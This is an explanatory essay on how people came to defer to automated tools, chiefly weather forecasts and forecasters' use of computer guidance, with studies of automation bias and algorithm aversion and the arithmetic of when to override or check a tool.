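# How everyday automated tools came to be relied on without question, and what this predicts for AI

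## What deferring to a tool means, and when it is reasonable

Deferring to an automated tool means acting on its output without forming or using one's own judgment. Someone who takes an umbrella because a phone shows rain, without looking at the sky, is deferring to a weather forecast. Five tools have made such deference ordinary. Weather forecasts predict conditions at a place over the coming hours or days, and now rely largely on computer simulations of the atmosphere. A credit score is a number that estimates, from a person's financial record, how likely that person is to repay a loan. A calculator does arithmetic. A spell-checker marks or replaces words that are not in its stored dictionary. A satnav is a device or app that uses satellite positioning to give turn-by-turn directions.

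People doubted all five tools when they first appeared, but most users now follow them without checking. This habit has mostly served people well, because the tools are usually right and people without them are slower and often do worse. It also leads to mistakes, which are sometimes serious. People now have to decide how far to follow AI systems, which answer a much wider range of questions than which route to take or what a sum comes to. The older tools provide a long record of how such habits form.

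Overriding a tool means deciding to act against its output after seeing it. Checking a tool means comparing its output with independent evidence before acting on it. A driver who turns after confirming the satnav's direction with a road sign has checked the satnav rather than deferred to it. A driver who defers makes the same turn, so deference is harder to measure than it looks.

### Trust, deference and how to measure them

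Trust is an attitude and deference is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A person may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust it because it keeps agreeing with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system in the right cases.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely warned airline pilots of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

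A survey would have recorded the pilots as cautious. To study behaviour instead, researchers often use override rates, which are the share of cases in which people acted against the tool. These rates come from records of real work with real stakes, but a low rate is ambiguous, because a loan officer who never departs from the credit score may have examined every file and agreed. Override rates also don't measure whether the overrides were good decisions.

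Planting errors in a tool's output removes much of the ambiguity. The experimenter makes the tool give a wrong answer that participants could recognize as wrong, as researchers have done with rigged calculators, and counts how many follow it. These experiments are artificial, since a rigged tool usually errs far more often than a real one and nobody suffers from the mistake. Most current experiments on AI advice (20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed) ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Researchers can then count both the good advice people refused and the bad advice they accepted.

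### Who is probably right in a disagreement

Take a yes-or-no question, a tool that answers such questions correctly with probability p, and a person who does so with probability q. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a question which fools one of them is no likelier than any other to fool the other. A disagreement can arise in two ways. Either the tool is right and the person wrong, which has probability p(1−q), or the person is right and the tool wrong, which has probability q(1−p). Given a disagreement, the probability that the tool is right is therefore:

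p(1−q) / [p(1−q) + q(1−p)]

Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, a person is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, we would expect 99 where only the tool is right and 9 where only the person is right. The tool is therefore right in 99 of 108 disagreements, or about 92%. Someone who overrides it every time they disagree will be right 90% of the time instead of 99%.

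This result depends little on whether the errors are independent. If the tool and the person tend to err on the same hard questions, they disagree less often, and the tool is right in an even larger share of their disagreements. If the person is right on every question that the tool gets wrong, the tool is still right in 100 disagreements out of 110, or about 91%. Shared errors have a greater effect on how far agreement can be trusted. The tool and the person are both wrong on one question in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but on ten in 1,000 if the person errs wherever the tool does.

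People tend to defer less often than is reasonable. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which decision-makers relied too little on advisers who were better than they were, even when they knew how accurate each party was. Part of the reason was that they would accept that the adviser knew more on average, "but not in this particular case". They especially underused the best advisers.

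The p and q above are averages, and a person can be much more reliable than average in a particular case. A driver who can see a river across the road ahead is much better than 90% reliable on whether the road is passable. If q is 0.9999 for that question and the satnav's reliability stays at 0.99, the satnav is right in only about 1% of disagreements. When p and q are equal, the formula gives 50%, so the rule is to override the tool when one's own reliability on the case at hand exceeds the tool's. Drivers who followed a satnav past a hazard in plain view broke that rule. "Not in this particular case" can therefore be a sound reason or a rationalisation, and a good test is whether the person has evidence that the tool lacked. The driver who sees the river does. A loan officer's feeling that an applicant seems honest might also count as such evidence, but the officer would need a record of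 earlier feelings, and of how those loans turned out, to know.

### When a check is worth its cost

A user who simply defers never discovers that there was anything to disagree about. Discovering it takes time or effort, and a check is worth making when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check

Suppose that a tool errs once in 1,000 uses, that a check catches half of the errors, and that an uncaught error costs £100. Each check then saves an expected 5p (0.001 × 0.5 × £100), so a check that takes 5p worth of the user's time breaks even. If the tool improves and errs only once in 10,000 uses, the same check saves half a penny, a tenth of what it costs.

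A rational user of the better tool stops checking it. Monitoring a tool less closely because it has been reliable is called automation complacency. Despite the critical name, the behaviour is correct as long as the likely errors don't justify the effort of checking. People seem to weigh effort against stakes in roughly this way. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when it would only mean misjudging the mood of a tweet.

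The calculation is weakest in its estimate of the loss. Suppose the error rate is still one in 10,000, but an error would lose £100 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and £1 million in the remaining one. A user who can recognise the dangerous case should check only that one, since the check costs 5p and is worth £50. A user who cannot recognise it faces an average loss of about £1,100 per error, so a check is worth 5.5p and the user should check every case. But almost all the cases this user has seen were £100 cases, where checking is not worth the effort. The user stops checking, which is sensible on the evidence available, and so misses the £1 million case.

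The error rate is hard to learn too. After 500 uses of a tool that errs once in 1,000, a user has a 61% chance of having encountered no errors. People can keep following even a terrible tool if they never learn the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The questions were difficult (participants in the first experiment scored 49% unaided, with two options to choose from), so people had little knowledge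 of their own to check the advice against. People who consult a tool are usually in the same position. Older tools differ a good deal in how much feedback their users get. Anyone can check a forecast against the next day's weather, but a lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

### The founding experiments

Studies have found that people rely on automated tools both too much and too little. Automation bias is a form of over-reliance. It means following an automated aid when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested it with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and they had to press a button in response to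 100 events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced the events. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student obeyed none. Yet they underrated the aid, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%.

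Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to 88.67 and the unaided students to 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the 88 events where it worked. The abstract of the published paper reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but this was true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. Deferring to the aid caused some errors but prevented more. If the aid had failed on fewer than 12 events, deferring would probably have helped even more.

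The bias was hard to reduce. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions made a difference. Telling students that they must verify did not reliably help. Students who had automation bias explained to them in advance obeyed 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, but the explanation had no effect on how many events they missed.

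Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs at least as well, often after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduces the idea with a driver who shrugs off picking a slow route but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake. Participants in the paper's five studies forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Only some had seen the model perform before choosing.

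In the largest study, with 1,036 people, the human forecasts of airline traffic had nearly twice the average error of the model's, so anyone who wanted the money should have chosen the model. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the raw data, reports that 302 of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform chose it (57%), against 217 of the 508 who had (43%). Most participants who saw both the human and model forecasts saw the model do better, and they too were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way.

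A result published four years later seemed to contradict this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. The man weighed 164 pounds. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of other people. The researchers measured weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves from the first guess divided by the distance from that guess to the advice. It averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, so at those averages someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from people. Here it made participants more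 accurate, because the advice was nearly correct and both groups moved too little towards it.

Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task from the aversion studies. Without having seen any results, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. The two papers are compatible, because people in the 2019 experiments had not watched the algorithm fail, and in the 2015 studies people were also more willing to bet on the model if they had not seen it perform. National security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their jobs, heavily discounted advice from any source and were less accurate than lay people when offered algorithmic advice.

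Later meta-analyses found that both effects depend on the circumstances. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They found appreciation where people believe that AI is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, with an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations. In other cases they found aversion, with an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. Calculators and satnavs easily meet the conditions for appreciation. Credit scores fit them less well, since an applicant may want a lender to hear about a divorce or an illness. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments and found a mild average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the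 most recent years.

Those averages measure attitudes to AI in general, so they barely test the narrower 2015 claim about what happens after people see an error. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman tested that claim in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, with four experiments that included a replication of an influential aversion study. People did avoid algorithms after seeing them err, but blatant mistakes, which even a non-expert confidently recognises, had more effect than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot. People also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm, which weakens the idea that people are especially intolerant of machines' errors. A tool whose errors look plausible can therefore keep its users' confidence even when it is just as wrong as one whose errors look absurd.

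## Weather forecasts and the public, 1861 to today

The first official weather forecast for the British public appeared in *The Times* on 1 August 1861. Robert FitzRoy, the naval officer who had captained HMS *Beagle* on Charles Darwin's voyage, wrote it while running a small government department that collected weather records from ships. After a disastrous gale in 1859, he had set up a service to warn ports of coming storms, and the warnings began in February 1861. According to the Met Office, the successor to FitzRoy's department, the government had approved the storm warnings but not the forecasts.

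Burton (1989) describes a simple method in *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905*. Observers at twenty coastal stations telegraphed their morning readings to London, and within an hour the department sent out forecasts for the next two days. Each forecast gave the expected wind for a district and one or two words on the weather. FitzRoy did not draw a weather map to make the forecasts. He assumed that weather systems moved roughly from west to east and interpreted changes in pressure, wind and temperature by rules drawn largely from experience.

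Readers took to the forecasts quickly. The BBC's *The birth of the weather forecast* reports that race-goers consulted them and that Queen Victoria asked FitzRoy about a sea crossing. The forecasts were also easy to mock, since anyone could compare the morning's forecast with the afternoon's weather. Anderson's *Predicting the Weather* describes how this daily scrutiny turned a fragile science into a public spectacle. Fone's *Curious Questions* recounts that the magazine *Punch* called FitzRoy "The First Admiral of the Blew", a pun on the naval rank of Admiral of the Blue.

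Some of the more serious opponents had money at stake. Ship owners lost revenue when a warning kept their captains in harbour, and would-be commercial forecasters could not easily sell forecasts that the government gave away. Augustus Smith, an MP who held the lease of the Isles of Scilly, told Parliament that the Board of Trade should not take on the functions of Aeolus, the god of the winds. FitzRoy replied that fewer ships in distress had put into Scilly's harbours since the warnings began, implying that Smith missed the harbour dues. Other critics were scientists, who thought FitzRoy had no proper method. The seamen who used the warnings overwhelmingly valued them.

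### How the forecasts stopped and the warnings came back

FitzRoy killed himself in April 1865, after years of overwork, money troubles and criticism. A committee under the scientist Francis Galton, already a critic of FitzRoy's methods, then examined the department. In April 1866 it recommended ending the daily forecasts. The Science Museum's *The man with the weather eye* quotes the committee's view that they were warranted "neither by science nor by experience". The last forecast appeared that May. The committee wanted to keep the storm warnings, but the Royal Society, which was to appoint the department's new supervisors, refused to let a scientific body issue warnings based on rules of thumb. The Board of Trade stopped the warnings on 7 December 1866, with eight days' notice.

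The committee had counted how often the warnings came true, and its result depended heavily on how it counted. When FitzRoy warned a stretch of coast with nine observing stations, the committee counted nine warnings, so if only one station recorded a gale, he scored 11%. Burton rescored the warnings by sea area, as the Met Office would have done in the 1980s, and counted a warning as correct if there was a gale anywhere along the stretch. For December 1863, the committee's method gives 236 correct warnings out of 387 (61%) and Burton's gives 68 out of 76 (90%). The committee's figure is closer to what a single harbour experienced, and Burton's is closer to what a captain sailing along the coast needed to know. Neither figure proves that FitzRoy could foresee storms, because each warning stood for 72 hours and gales are common around Britain in December, so some warnings would have come true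 by luck.

Ports, chambers of commerce and several scientists protested at once. Joseph Baxendell, of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, pointed out that engineers relied on the known strength of metals without a full theory of it, and argued that a predictive science advances by comparing its predictions with events. In May 1867 a large deputation went to see the President of the Board of Trade, and the Board told the new supervising committee to deal with storm warnings or lose its grant. The service resumed that December, but its telegrams reported only storms already in progress, and sailors had to guess where a storm was heading. Proper warnings returned in 1874 and public forecasts in 1879. As late as 1887 the head of the office said that its forecasting principles were mainly FitzRoy's.

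So people relied on the warnings before scientists approved of them, and the scientists dropped their objections without having found a much better method. Sailors judged the warnings by results. They may have judged too generously, since gales are common in winter and some warnings would have come true by chance, but a needless day in harbour was far less harmful than a wreck.

### Weather prophets and umbrellas in the United States

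The US government began issuing short-term forecasts in 1871, competing with almanacs and with private forecasters who made predictions a month or even a year ahead. In 1903 and 1904, Alton Elmer sold three-day forecasts to newspapers and businesses, while the US Weather Bureau rarely looked beyond 48 hours (Pietruska, 2018). Elmer advertised a success rate often higher than the government's, although he worked from the Bureau's own morning map. Willis Moore, the Bureau's chief, campaigned against long-range forecasters as frauds, but after leaving office he tried to sell long-range forecasts himself.

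By 1894, official forecasts had enough authority to be worth faking. Pietruska records in *A Tornado is Coming!* that Congress made counterfeiting a weather forecast a misdemeanour that year, punishable by a $500 fine or ninety days in prison. In 1863, storm warnings falsely attributed to FitzRoy had alarmed people in Portugal and Gibraltar.

Yet the public was far from convinced. Pietruska's *Propheteering* (2009) describes Americans of the period as "at once desirous and dismissive of forecasts". Pietruska's later book, *Looking Forward*, describes how they lived with that doubt. According to S-USIH's *Review of Looking Forward* (2018), people learned not to trust the forecast, but not to defy it either. If the forecast was for rain, they took an umbrella even when they expected to stay dry.

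This is perfectly rational. An umbrella is worth carrying when:

chance of rain × trouble of getting wet > trouble of carrying it

If getting soaked is ten times as annoying as carrying an umbrella all day, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10%. Someone can therefore act on a forecast of rain while believing that it will probably be wrong. Such a person needs the forecaster to give the chance of rain, not just predict "rain".

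### Rain probabilities, calibration and skill

At first, forecasters tried to hide their doubt. When Francis Reichelderfer took over the Weather Bureau at the end of 1938, he promised that its forecasters would use "probably" less often, a term TIME called a "weasel word". In 1965 the Bureau reversed course and began issuing a percentage chance of rain across the country. The percentage refers to measurable rain at any given point in the forecast area, which also settles the kind of question about how to score forecasts that had hurt FitzRoy. According to the History News Network's *Four Myths About the Weather*, forecasts a century ago covered areas hundreds of miles across, so a shower somewhere in the area could make a forecast correct while most residents stayed dry.

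Checking a 30% forecast takes many days with the same forecast. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Of 100 days given a 30% chance of rain, about 30 should be wet, though chance alone could easily make it 25 or 35. If 60 are wet, the forecaster has been understating the risk. To anyone who understands the number, rain after a 30% forecast is not the kind of blatant mistake that puts people off algorithms.

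A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose that 30 days in 100 are wet. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 days, 18 of which are wet, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of which are wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score reflects the difference by averaging the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better, and the first forecaster scores 0.21 while the second scores 0.12. Meteorologists use the word "skill" for improvement over a simple baseline. Measured against the constant 30% forecast, the second forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or 43%.

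Weather forecasters turned out to be very well calibrated. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that the rain probabilities issued by Chicago forecasters closely matched how often it rained. Daipha writes in *Masters of Uncertainty* that weather forecasters are better calibrated than stockbrokers or physicians, and attributes this to almost immediate feedback.

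Broadcasters have a weaker record. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) cites evidence that the Weather Channel exaggerated the chance of rain, and that New Yorkers in the 1890s saw biased forecasts before baseball games. Broadcasters have an obvious motive to overstate the risk, since viewers are more likely to complain about getting soaked after a dry forecast than about carrying an umbrella for nothing. But the exaggeration hurts viewers who want to weigh the trouble of carrying an umbrella against the risk of getting soaked. Temperature forecasts do not typically have this bias.

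Forecasts have improved steadily, largely because forecasters now start from computer simulations. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the gain at about one day per decade, meaning a six-day forecast was then as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Iowa Public Radio (2023) listed fairly accurate ten-day forecasts among the things people take for granted. Shrader and colleagues found that the typical error of the US National Weather Service's next-day temperature forecasts fell by about a fifth between 2005 and 2017, from 1.37°C to 1.08°C. Using the average temperature for the place and time of year instead would have produced errors about four times as large. Few people could beat the forecast from their own sense of the season, so they have good reason to defer to it on tomorrow's temperature.

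### What happens when the forecast is wrong

People who follow forecasts should suffer when the forecasts are wrong, and Shrader and colleagues looked for this effect in death records. They matched deaths in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the actual temperature in the county and the forecast issued the day before, for 13.6 million combinations of county and day. In effect, they compared equally hot or cold days in the same county and month that had different forecasts. Forecasters already use what they know about the coming weather, so the remaining errors should be close to random. They added up deaths over six days to allow for people who would have died within the week anyway.

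On days with a forecast 24-hour average above 30°C, each degree that the forecast was too cool led to 0.073 extra deaths per 100,000 people. That is about 3% of an average day's deaths, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%. Forecasts that were too hot had no detectable effect. On days forecast to be below freezing, each degree that the forecast was too warm added about 0.6%, while forecasts that were too cold did no measurable harm. The extra deaths seem to occur because forecasts lead people to prepare for milder weather than they get.

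Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States, with a statistical margin of roughly 1,000 to 3,500. In a March 2022 draft, they had estimated 1,700. Few of these lives would be saved on extremely hot days, because the average American sees only about six a year. Well over half would be saved on days forecast to average between 15°C and 30°C, which are far more common, though an error on those days does less harm.

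Other records also show that people change their plans. In a national survey of how Americans spend their time, on very hot days with the same actual temperature, people had 40 fewer minutes of leisure and did more housework and paid work when the forecast was one degree higher. Households also used 0.14% more electricity. The effect on deaths stayed the same after accounting for official heat warnings, so the warnings do not explain it.

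Much of this is deference. Most people who plan tomorrow around a forecast have made no estimate of their own, and if they had reliably corrected the forecast's errors, those errors would not have led to deaths. Deferring is also reasonable, since people rarely have better evidence the evening before. But if the day turns out hotter than forecast, someone who feels the heat and still keeps to a plan made for milder weather is close to showing automation bias, though some plans are hard to change by then. The death records do not show whether people died because of a bad plan made the night before or because they failed to abandon it.

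People also seem to rely more on forecasts when the forecasts are better. Shrader and colleagues found that forecasts had less effect on deaths in counties where they were usually less accurate, which would fit with residents having learned to take them less seriously. The comparison is noisy, and the counties differ in many other ways, but surveys support the same conclusion. Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Weather Forecasts*, asked Americans what temperature they would expect after a forecast high of 75°F, and nearly all gave a range rather than 75°F exactly. They were also less confident in forecasts that reached further ahead. People who read forecasts this way may never check them, but their trust is fairly well founded.

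### False alarms

Warnings of rare and dangerous weather strain this trust more. If missing a tornado is much worse than sheltering for nothing, forecasters should warn even when a tornado is unlikely, and most warnings will then be false alarms. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms. A household has even more reason to doubt them, because a warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, even though nearly everyone there sees nothing. Galton's committee judged storm warnings much as a household would.

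Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher recent rate of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This is probably because residents had stopped taking shelter, although the casualty figures do not show how people responded to the warnings.

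In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide night after night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer aid advised them but sometimes raised false alarms. Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was either very high or very low, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

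## Forecasters and computer guidance, 1955 to 2026

American meteorologists began running computer forecasts routinely in 1955, and forecasters have since worked from guidance, meaning computer-produced forecast values that they may accept or change. Many doubted it at first. Snellman (1977) recalls in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* that "wise old forecasters" said computers would never produce a decent forecast. But after 1958, guidance reached forecasters at the US national centre early enough for them to use it, and the quality of their charts rose sharply.

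Unlike most of the public, forecasters have the training to question the computer's guidance. Researchers can compare both the guidance and the issued forecast with the actual weather to measure whether experts improve on a good tool when they override it.

### How computers and forecasters make a forecast

Guidance begins with observations from weather stations, balloons, satellites and radar. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how software looks for faulty readings and merges the rest with a recent model forecast, which fills the gaps between stations. The result, called an analysis, is an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A physical model then uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate the state of the atmosphere a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the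 day being forecast. Forecasting centres also run ensembles, sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If the runs diverge widely, the forecast is uncertain.

The next step is statistical correction. A model that treats a valley town as part of the surrounding hillside may get the town's night-time temperatures wrong in the same way week after week. Model output statistics, or MOS, corrects such errors using equations that relate a model's past output to the weather that followed at each station. MOS became routinely available to US forecasters in 1972.

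Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, set out a simpler correction, which this national forecasting office was using in 2012. For each place, software keeps a running estimate of the model's bias:

new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error

The method then subtracts the new bias from the next forecast. Suppose a model has been running 2°C too warm and its latest forecast was 4°C too warm. The new bias is 2.04°C, so a raw forecast of 20°C becomes 17.96°C. With daily updates, an error loses half its influence in about 34 days. The method therefore removes persistent errors well but adapts slowly when weather patterns change.

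The forecaster is the last step in making the forecast. At the Weather Prediction Center, forecasters chose how much weight to give each model and could then edit the resulting temperatures at 448 points. Software spread their edits across the map. If forecasters made no edits, they issued the weighted blend unchanged.

### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman was head of scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service. In January 1977 he told the American Meteorological Society that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the computer guidance, put it into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. Many forecasters did this, and he called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

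Snellman credited automation with a tremendous improvement in forecasts, and he wanted more of it, including small computers in local offices that would let forecasters run their own models. But he objected to a plan some managers favored, which would confine forecasters to the first few hours of the forecast and use the guidance unchanged for everything later.

Snellman argued that forecasters who departed from guidance usually drew criticism if they were wrong but seldom drew praise if they were right. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that a change would improve the forecast. The change would probably serve the public better, but the forecaster faces a 40% chance of blame and has little hope of credit, so deferring is safer. Snellman also feared that forecasters would lose their skills. He compared a forecaster who accepts guidance until a crisis comes to an athlete who has to play in a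 big game without ever practising.

His evidence that the habit was already harming forecasts was weak. The accuracy of Chicago's forecasts had slipped for six years and then recovered for two, and he admitted that he needed more information to be confident of the cause. National charts had stopped improving after 1969, but he acknowledged that the guidance might have too.

An experiment in his own region was more persuasive. From December 1975, the region ranked its offices each week by how much their rain probabilities improved on MOS, and sent them the results. That winter the offices issued the best rain probabilities in the region's history, and in the later forecast periods they beat MOS by more than ever before. The experiment covered only one winter and had no comparison group, but it suggests that forecasters had been deferring to MOS partly because they had no reason to do otherwise.

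Snellman also had figures on rare but important conditions at 16 airports. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud was lower than 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS. For visibility below three miles, they predicted about a third and MOS 13%. The official scoring system nevertheless rated forecasters and MOS about equal. Snellman blamed the scoring, though his percentages leave out false alarms.

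### How much forecasters' changes improve on guidance

*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, a later study by Baars, Mass and Albright, compared official forecasts for 30 US cities with MOS from four models between July and early November 2003. The forecasters' average temperature error was 8% to 12% smaller than that of any single version of MOS, but a plain average of the four versions did slightly better than the forecasters. The table gives the average temperature error in °F and the Brier score for rain. Lower is better for both.

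| Period | Temperature, forecasters | Temperature, average of MOS | Rain, forecasters | Rain, average of MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 2.04 | 2.10 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| First night | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| Second day | 2.51 | 2.52 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Second night | 2.60 | 2.43 | 0.098 | 0.093 |

The forecasters were slightly more accurate than the guidance on daytime highs and less accurate on everything else. Even when the temperature had risen or fallen by 10°F (5.6°C) in a day, which is when one might expect expertise to help, their average error was 3.64°F, compared with 3.48°F for the averaged guidance. When the guidance for daytime highs was too cool in summer, the official forecasts were too, but by slightly less. The forecasters were apparently following MOS and correcting part of a bias they had noticed.

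Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, extended the comparison to a full year at 29 locations. The average of the MOS versions matched or beat the forecasters at nearly every location, and an average weighted by each version's past performance did better still. Forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

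Novak and colleagues tested forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center, who see more models than most forecasters do. For rain, they used the threat score, which divides the number of correct forecasts of an event by the sum of those correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. A higher score is better, and correctly forecasting no heavy rain does not count towards it. They compared the forecasters with single models and with guidance that combined many model runs and corrected their biases.

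| Forecast | Forecasters against single models or MOS | Forecasters against the best corrected ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 inch of rain, day 1 | 20–40% better than two US models, 5–15% better than the European model | No significant difference in 2012 |
| At least 3 inches of rain, day 1 | Significantly better than the European model in 2011 and 2012 | Similar |
| At least 3 inches of rain, day 3 | No significant difference in 2011 and 2012 | No significant difference |
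| Daily high temperature, days 3 to 7 | 4–9% smaller error than MOS | Significantly worse on days 5 to 7 |

An improvement of 20% to 40% is large. At the rate the main US global model was improving, it would have taken about 13 years to match the forecasters at predicting an inch of rain. But the corrected ensemble already matched them, and its rain forecasts were ready at least an hour before their deadline.

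Forecasters cut the error in MOS temperatures by about 5% when they made slight changes, and by about 15% when they made changes of 8°F (4.4°C) or more, which they rarely did. One likely reason is that statistical correction depends on similar past cases, and unusual weather has few of them. In such weather, forecasters may, for example, recognise a false tropical storm in a model's forecast and remove it from the blend. But MOS was easier to improve on than the corrected ensemble, and Novak and colleagues did not test whether these large changes would have improved on the ensemble too.

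Guidance kept gaining on human forecasters. *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) compared official forecasts from September 2012 to September 2014 with MOS guidance based on the European model. The guidance was nearly as accurate as the official forecasts for daily highs, and more accurate for overnight lows and the chance of rain.

Defenders of human forecasters object that such averages mostly reflect ordinary days. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) reports on a forum of up to 200 meteorologists, who generally wanted scoring to concentrate on difficult and high-impact weather. The objection has merit, as Snellman's airport figures illustrate. But the three-inch rainfall test attempted to focus on such weather, and forecasters still failed to beat the best guidance.

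So Snellman was right that forecasters could improve on the guidance of his day, but his prediction that quality would suffer if they stopped trying now looks doubtful for ordinary weather. By 2012, a seven-day forecast of the daily high was as accurate as a three-day forecast had been in the late 1980s, mostly because the guidance had improved. His concern about lost practice is unresolved, because these studies scored forecasts made with guidance and so provide little evidence of how well the same people would forecast without it.

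### From writing forecasts to editing a blend

Forecasters used to type official US forecasts as text. *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) describes the move to a national digital database, in which the forecast is a grid of values covering the country. From the late 1990s, forecasters increasingly filled this grid from a model and then edited it. Forecasters who type a forecast must at least copy each number, but those who start with a filled grid can issue it unchanged and only have to do work if they want to override the model.

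Some people at the forum suggested going further and making meteorologists "forecast managers" who, like airline pilots, would step in only at critical moments. Snellman had used the example of the athlete to argue against a very similar arrangement. The Weather Channel adopted a version of it called "Human Over the Loop". According to the 2022 article by Stuart and colleagues, observations and model output flow through the channel's database while meteorologists apply filters and edit areas of the map.

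The National Weather Service now starts its forecasts from the National Blend of Models, which combines about twenty models and ensembles. Manikin and Rudack (2026) explain in *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* that for temperature, wind speed and cloud cover, software tracks each model's errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days, corrects for them, and gives more weight to models that have recently done well. For the chance of rain, visibility and snow accumulation, no map of what actually happened is reliable enough to score the models against. A group of forecasters and researchers therefore chose fixed weights, in decisions that Manikin and Rudack call "very subjective". Human judgment thus enters a blended rain probability through weights chosen in advance, without anyone assessing that day's weather.

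The blend is now the Weather Service's gridded forecast for days 4 to 7 across the contiguous United States, and the Weather Prediction Center makes only minor edits, in consultation with local offices. For the first three days, local offices start from the blend and make their own changes, though the Service intends to pursue a national process for those days too. This is roughly the division of labour that Snellman opposed, except that the forecasters' share has grown from a few hours to a few days. The verification results support this division fairly well, since by 2012 the best guidance had become more accurate than the Center's temperature forecasts for days 5 to 7.

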